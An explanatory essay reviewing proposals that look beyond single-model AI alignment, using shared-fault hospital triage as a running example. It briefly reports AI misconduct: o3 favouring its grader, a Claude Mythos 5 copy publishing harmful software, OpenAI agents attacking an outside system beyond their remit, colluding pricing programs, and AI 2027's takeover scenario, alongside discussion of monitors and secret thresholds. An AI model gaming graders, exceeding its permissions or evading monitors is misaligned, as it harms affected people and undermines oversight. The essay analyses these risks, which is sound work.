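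The inspector could find the shared fault by comparing the hospitals' records for the same nights. Any two products would fail together on one night in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on about one night in 200 if they shared the model. Asking the suppliers which model they use would be quicker, but their answers might not be enough, since models with different brand names often make the same mistakes.

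Moving one hospital to an unrelated product with the same 1 per cent failure rate would reduce the chance of a total failure to about 0.005 × 0.01, or one night in 20,000 (once in 55 years). One hospital could not treat the whole city's emergencies, so the city would need to move more than one, and perhaps keep staff who can still sort patients without a computer. These precautions do not require a better model, and they apply whether the fault is a software error or an unintended aim.

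### Negotiating what a system is for

Hospitals would also have to decide what counts as a failure. Kotsialos and Vassilakopoulou (2025), in *AI Alignment as Infrastructuring*, argue that alignment in health care should be a continuing process of negotiation and adaptation, because equity, privacy and efficiency often conflict there. They worry that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behaviour, turns this process into a calculation. A system that watched nurses discussing patients in a crowded corridor might infer that they cared little about privacy, but the nurses, if asked, could explain that the only private room was full.

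This conceptual paper supports its case with argument rather than a hospital trial. Negotiation would help with a dispute over whether the sickest patients or the longest-waiting ones should come first, but it would not reveal a fault in a base model that nobody in the hospital had heard of. It also takes time from people who have little to spare, and when they can't agree, somebody still has to set the system's rules for the night.

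*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by Travis LaCroix, gives a fuller account of who that somebody might be. LaCroix borrows the principal–agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who may not do what the principal wants. In his version the agent is an AI system, and things can go wrong in three ways:

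- **Objectives.** The system pursues a poor substitute for the real goal. A triage program that minimises the average wait may keep complicated cases waiting.
- **Information.** The people in charge can't see or check what the system is doing.
- **Principals.** The people with a stake in the system want different things, and some of them have no say.

Different institutions deal with each of these problems. Review boards, regulators and liability law can limit what a system pursues. Audits, incident reports and disclosure rules spread information, and public consultation gives more people a say. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, consulting more people makes the objective harder to write down. LaCroix expects these problems to get harder as systems become more general and more widely used. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting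 the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow goal that few people dispute.

LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, rather than whether it is aligned. He also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment when the goal is complex, because anyone who could measure the gap between the substitute and the real goal could use the measurement to build a better substitute. But a measurement that is too slow or expensive for training can still be good enough for judging a system. A year later, a hospital can count the patients who died because the program ranked them too low and use that count to decide whether to keep the program, though the count comes too late to guide those rankings.

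His account is weaker on where unwanted aims come from. He writes that artificial agents have no values of their own, only objectives that people program. But training can produce tendencies that nobody programmed. The late version of o3 tended to favour its grader, though its developers had not asked for that. The hospital would need to know about such tendencies as well as its own badly chosen target.

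### Institutions with AI members

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas propose building institutions for AI systems as well as for people. They expect there to be billions of AI agents, and they compare RLHF to a parent correcting a child, a method that doesn't scale to those numbers. Large human societies rely on institutions with defined roles rather than on each person's virtue. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. Evans and colleagues call the equivalent for AI "institutional alignment".

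They would give governments AI systems built to check other AI systems, including those used by private firms and other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for unfair effects on particular groups, and a court's AI might test whether an executive agency's AI risk scores meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they write, a financial regulator would be sending out business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading programs that collude. People would still work in these institutions alongside the AI systems, and no person or machine would regulate itself.

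Part of their argument is that intelligence is social even inside a single model, where reasoning can look like a "society of thought". The proposal doesn't depend on that claim, since auditing a hiring program is sensible whether or not any debate goes on inside it.

The courtroom comparison leaves out the rules about who may fill each role, which are much of what makes courts work. Judges need training, other officials can remove them, and they may not hear cases involving their relatives. If the labour department's auditor and the company's hiring program run on the same base model, the auditor is in effect judging a relative, and may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. Institutional alignment therefore needs rules about what each model was built from. Such rules will be hard to meet while most of the best-known agents depend on three model families.

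Evans and colleagues call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong", and say that it leads governments to try to prevent a technology that may never exist. They may be right about the single mind, but a government could still guard against both possibilities by paying for auditors and for research on how one very capable model might escape their audits.

### A market with brakes

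Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), five researchers at Google DeepMind, make a more detailed proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They concede much of the critics' charge, writing that most safety and alignment methods assume "a single powerful A(G)I entity". They think general intelligence might appear first as a patchwork of agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could send a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. A large enough network of such agents might be able to do anything a person can, and it might not be clear when it had reached that point.

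They expect a patchwork mainly because firms will not pay for the strongest model when a cheaper, specialized one can do the job. They also argue that no single agent comes close to general ability, citing limits on the length of software tasks that most models can complete. Agents have improved since, which weakens this second argument but not the one about cost.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade services. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. An agent that wanted a high-risk job would put down a deposit and lose it if it behaved badly. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95 per cent identical to existing entries would pay a high fee, because the duplicates would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. "Circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading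 when activity rose suddenly, as they do on stock exchanges.

The other layers are safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation backed by insurance. Monitors would watch the whole network for sudden gains in what agents can do together, for power concentrating in a few places, and for clusters becoming a stable "intelligence core". Some monitoring thresholds would stay secret so agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

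In the hospital example, a map of which agents depend on which would reveal the shared model before it failed. The brakes would be less useful, because an emergency department can't suspend triage the way an exchange can suspend trading for 15 minutes. A regulator would have to arrange a substitute before allowing anyone to use them.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that the four layers protect people well only if they fail for different reasons. But they also list it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, since this makes the agents less likely to work against each other. The same similarity could make several layers fail together. They acknowledge more openly that somebody has to run the identity register and the brakes, and that whoever gains control of them, whether a company or a group of agents, could turn them off or use them as a weapon.

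### Aiming at different technology

All these proposals accept that companies will go on building autonomous agents. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to that aim. They criticise what they call "actually existing AI", large companies' pursuit of machines that match and then surpass people's general abilities. They see it as committed to competing with people, acting without them, and concentrating money and decisions in a few hands. As an extreme case of this concentration, they cite the billion dollars that Microsoft invested, through OpenAI, in the development of GPT-3 by about 150 staff. By their rough estimate, each of those staff controlled about as much investment as an employee of the Soviet planning agency did in 1975.

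Instead, they want technology that complements people, lets more of them take part in setting goals, and supports many approaches at once. Their examples include Wikipedia, the computer mouse and on-screen windows, and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation. They would study how each new technology has affected jobs and have companies report its likely effect on the distribution of wealth and power, as many already report on the environment.

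This proposal would change the hospitals most. They would buy a tool that helps nurses judge patients rather than one that replaces their judgement. When the shared model failed, the nurses would still know how to sort patients. The proposal deals more directly than any other with what happens to people's skills, though the hospitals might have to pay for more nurses.

The evidence is less persuasive than the example. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality since about the 1980s, but they acknowledge that most of that automation did not use the tools people now call AI. They also say they can't measure the combined value of the projects they admire. If one country or company follows their advice while others build autonomous agents, its hospitals will still have to deal with those agents.

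James Evans co-wrote both *How AI Fails Us* (2021) and the 2026 proposal for institutional alignment, so the two are not independent. *How AI Fails Us* called for rejecting the focus on autonomous, human-like intelligence. In the 2026 proposal, Evans expected trillions of agents and wanted institutions to govern them. Both texts treat intelligence as social but take different positions on agents, so that idea alone doesn't settle whether to build them.

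| Proposal | What to measure | Who acts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotsialos and Vassilakopoulou | No fixed measure; values stay under negotiation | People involved in health care, with researchers | Who decides when they disagree |
| LaCroix | Whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost | Review boards, regulators, auditors, affected communities | How to compare systems |
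| Evans and colleagues | How well each agent performs its role | AI systems and people who check one another | Checkers that share the faults they look for |
| Tomašev and colleagues | What agents can do together, and what they depend on | Market operators, trained overseers, insurers, regulators | Services that nobody can safely stop |
| Siddarth and colleagues | Effects on jobs, and on who holds wealth and power | Funders, researchers, policymakers | Autonomous agents that others build anyway |

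### What alignment researchers had already said

Alignment researchers can reply that much of this is their own work. Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019 while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk. He argued that very advanced AI was more likely to come from many services, each with a limited task, than from one agent with its own goals. Under his model, a hospital might use one service to read scans and another to plan shifts, and neither would have long-term aims. Tomašev and colleagues name his model as a forerunner of theirs, and Siddarth and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to the view they criticise.

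In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI risk researcher Andrew Critch described how many AI systems could cause a disaster without any one of them seizing power. In his scenario, companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and grow too complicated for regulators to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live. Replacing any one company would not help, because another would take its place. Critch concluded that researchers should study such processes as well as the agents in them.

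*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to governments and culture. States and markets have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, that need weakens. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to fear a strike. People could lose control of their institutions in this way even without a sudden takeover or a hostile AI.

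This argument depends on the distinction between humans and AI that the critics call false. It concerns how much of an institution's work people still do, and nobody can determine that without counting people and machines separately. The distinction here is about who has bargaining power, and it doesn't require the members of either group to act together.

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, look at smaller groups of agents. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a transport company must work together to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government prefers its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could cooperate well and still neglect people whom none of them represents. Carichon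 and colleagues therefore want researchers to study together whether agents agree on the task, whether each serves its user, and whether the result is acceptable to human beings in general.

These works show that some alignment researchers have looked beyond the case of one AI facing one humanity, so any critic who thinks that nobody in the field has done so is wrong. But the critics are right about where most of the effort has gone. Carichon and colleagues found little research on whether groups of agents stay true to human values, and Tomašev and colleagues say that the patchwork idea has received far less attention than the idea of a single powerful system.

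### What an infrastructural view could miss

A map of suppliers will not stop one capable model from doing harm. The copy of Claude Mythos 5 that published harmful software during a security test acted alone. Dependence also makes the individual model matter more, because a model with a harmful aim can do more damage when more hospitals rely on it. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and require each agent to be aligned before it enters their market.

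Sharing responsibility can also leave no one accountable. If all ten triage products fail, the developer of the base model can blame the suppliers for using it in medicine, the suppliers can blame the developer for the fault, and the hospitals can say that they bought approved products. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and point out that the law has already solved a version of it by holding a company liable as a single body, without first working out which employee was at fault. A city could similarly make each hospital liable to its patients and then let it recover the damages from its suppliers.

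A harder question is whether institutions can work when their members are misaligned. Human institutions don't require their members to be virtuous. The American founders, whom Evans and colleagues cite, designed a government for people who would abuse power if they could, and set their ambitions against one another. But copies of one model may not differ from one another as people do. It also isn't clear what would deter an AI agent. People can be deterred by the threat of losing their money, reputations or freedom, but when an agent forfeits a deposit, its owner loses the money.

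Agents can also lead each other astray. When agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages in the incident at OpenAI, one recognised that attacking an outside system was beyond what it was supposed to do, but continued anyway, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages. An institution that relies on its members to report one another would get little help from agents like these.

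### Großmann's case against solving alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) gives the most sweeping argument for looking beyond the model. It makes three claims, each meant to hold even if the one before it fails.

Großmann argues first that alignment is not well defined. If people call a system misaligned whenever it leads to harm, the word explains nothing. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its users would have been delighted. If transformers later caused a disaster, it would make little sense to say that the AI had been misaligned all along. But if alignment means matching a target that people set in advance, they have to agree on the target, and their values differ and change. AI can also change them. A chatbot that makes millions of people more comfortable with letting AI decide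 will later seem better aligned, because it has changed the standard people judge it by.

His second claim is that alignment cannot be solved even with a fixed target. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a sufficiently powerful program's actions will cause harm. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training does not guarantee alignment either. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 500 times a day if people use it 500 million times a day.

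The mathematics supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and they apply to ordinary software as well. No procedure can check every possible program, but engineers can write a particular program, such as a railway signal controller, so that they can prove it safe. This is much harder for AI because nobody writes a language model line by line. Still, a good solution may not require a general guarantee, and the hospitals would be content with a failure rate low enough to plan around.

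The third claim, that alignment is not sufficient, is the most convincing. In predictive policing, officers sent to an area record more crime there, so the program sends even more officers. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. An assistant that gives a small group of hackers only permissible help, such as explaining unfamiliar software, may still enable an attack that they would otherwise have abandoned. AI can also make it so easy to submit comments or applications to a public office that staff can't keep up, even though each submission is harmless.

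Großmann also cites experiments on groups of agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents which tend to conform can push a population towards the opposite of the position each would take alone. Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decision just by changing the order in which identical agents spoke. In another experiment, organisations of models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on the constitution's ethical principles. Großmann notes that none of these experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The ten triage products illustrate the same point without an experiment, since each can meet its target while the city's system as a whole does not.

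He concludes that societies should stop waiting for a solution and become more resilient by watching the effects of AI after release and holding those who deploy it accountable. He still wants technical alignment research to continue.

Takeover researchers could accept most of his premises and draw a different conclusion. Großmann criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, for calling for a halt to development until the alignment problem is solved. If he is right that nobody can solve it, the institute could reply that the halt should be permanent. In preferring resilience, he assumes that societies will survive their failures and learn from them. Takeover researchers dispute this assumption, though it is plausible for failures such as an overwhelmed public office.

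### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two widely read texts from April 2025 took opposite sides on whether institutions would have time to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of changing organisations to use them. They expected the largest economic effects to take decades, which would leave people and institutions in control throughout.

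They also argued that many safeguards belong outside the model. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model has no way to determine whether the email is for advertising or fraud. An email provider can see that thousands of strangers have received the same suspicious link, so it is in a much better position to stop the fraud. The infrastructural argument is strongest here, because alignment training can't give the model the information it lacks.

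*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, described a much faster course of events. In it, a leading company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, until huge numbers of copies of one model do most of the work. The model develops aims its developers did not intend. Staff find evidence of this, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down while a foreign rival catches up. In one of the two endings, the company presses on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. Hospitals and email providers have little influence on the decisive events, because these happen inside the company within a few months.

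In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team responds to Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that people are already adopting AI faster than the comparison with electricity implies, since doctors and other professionals use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to change. They also argue that AI that could automate research would avoid the delays that held back earlier inventions. Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions shape what AI does, but points out that institutions also change in response to AI and can create new dangers as they do.

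Later in 2025 the two teams jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much more general and capable kind, and that this kind would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They disagreed about how likely that was. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that nobody should put current AI in charge of critical systems, and that audits and reporting by AI companies would help.

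The hospitals could act on those last points without knowing which team was right about the timing. They could keep a doctor or nurse in charge of triage, ask which base model each product uses, and report failures to one another. These precautions would help against a shared fault however fast AI develops. They would do little about the events in *AI 2027*, which begin inside the company that makes the model. To detect those events early, someone would have to measure how much of the company's research its own AI was doing and test how that AI behaved when it had no sign that anyone was checking.
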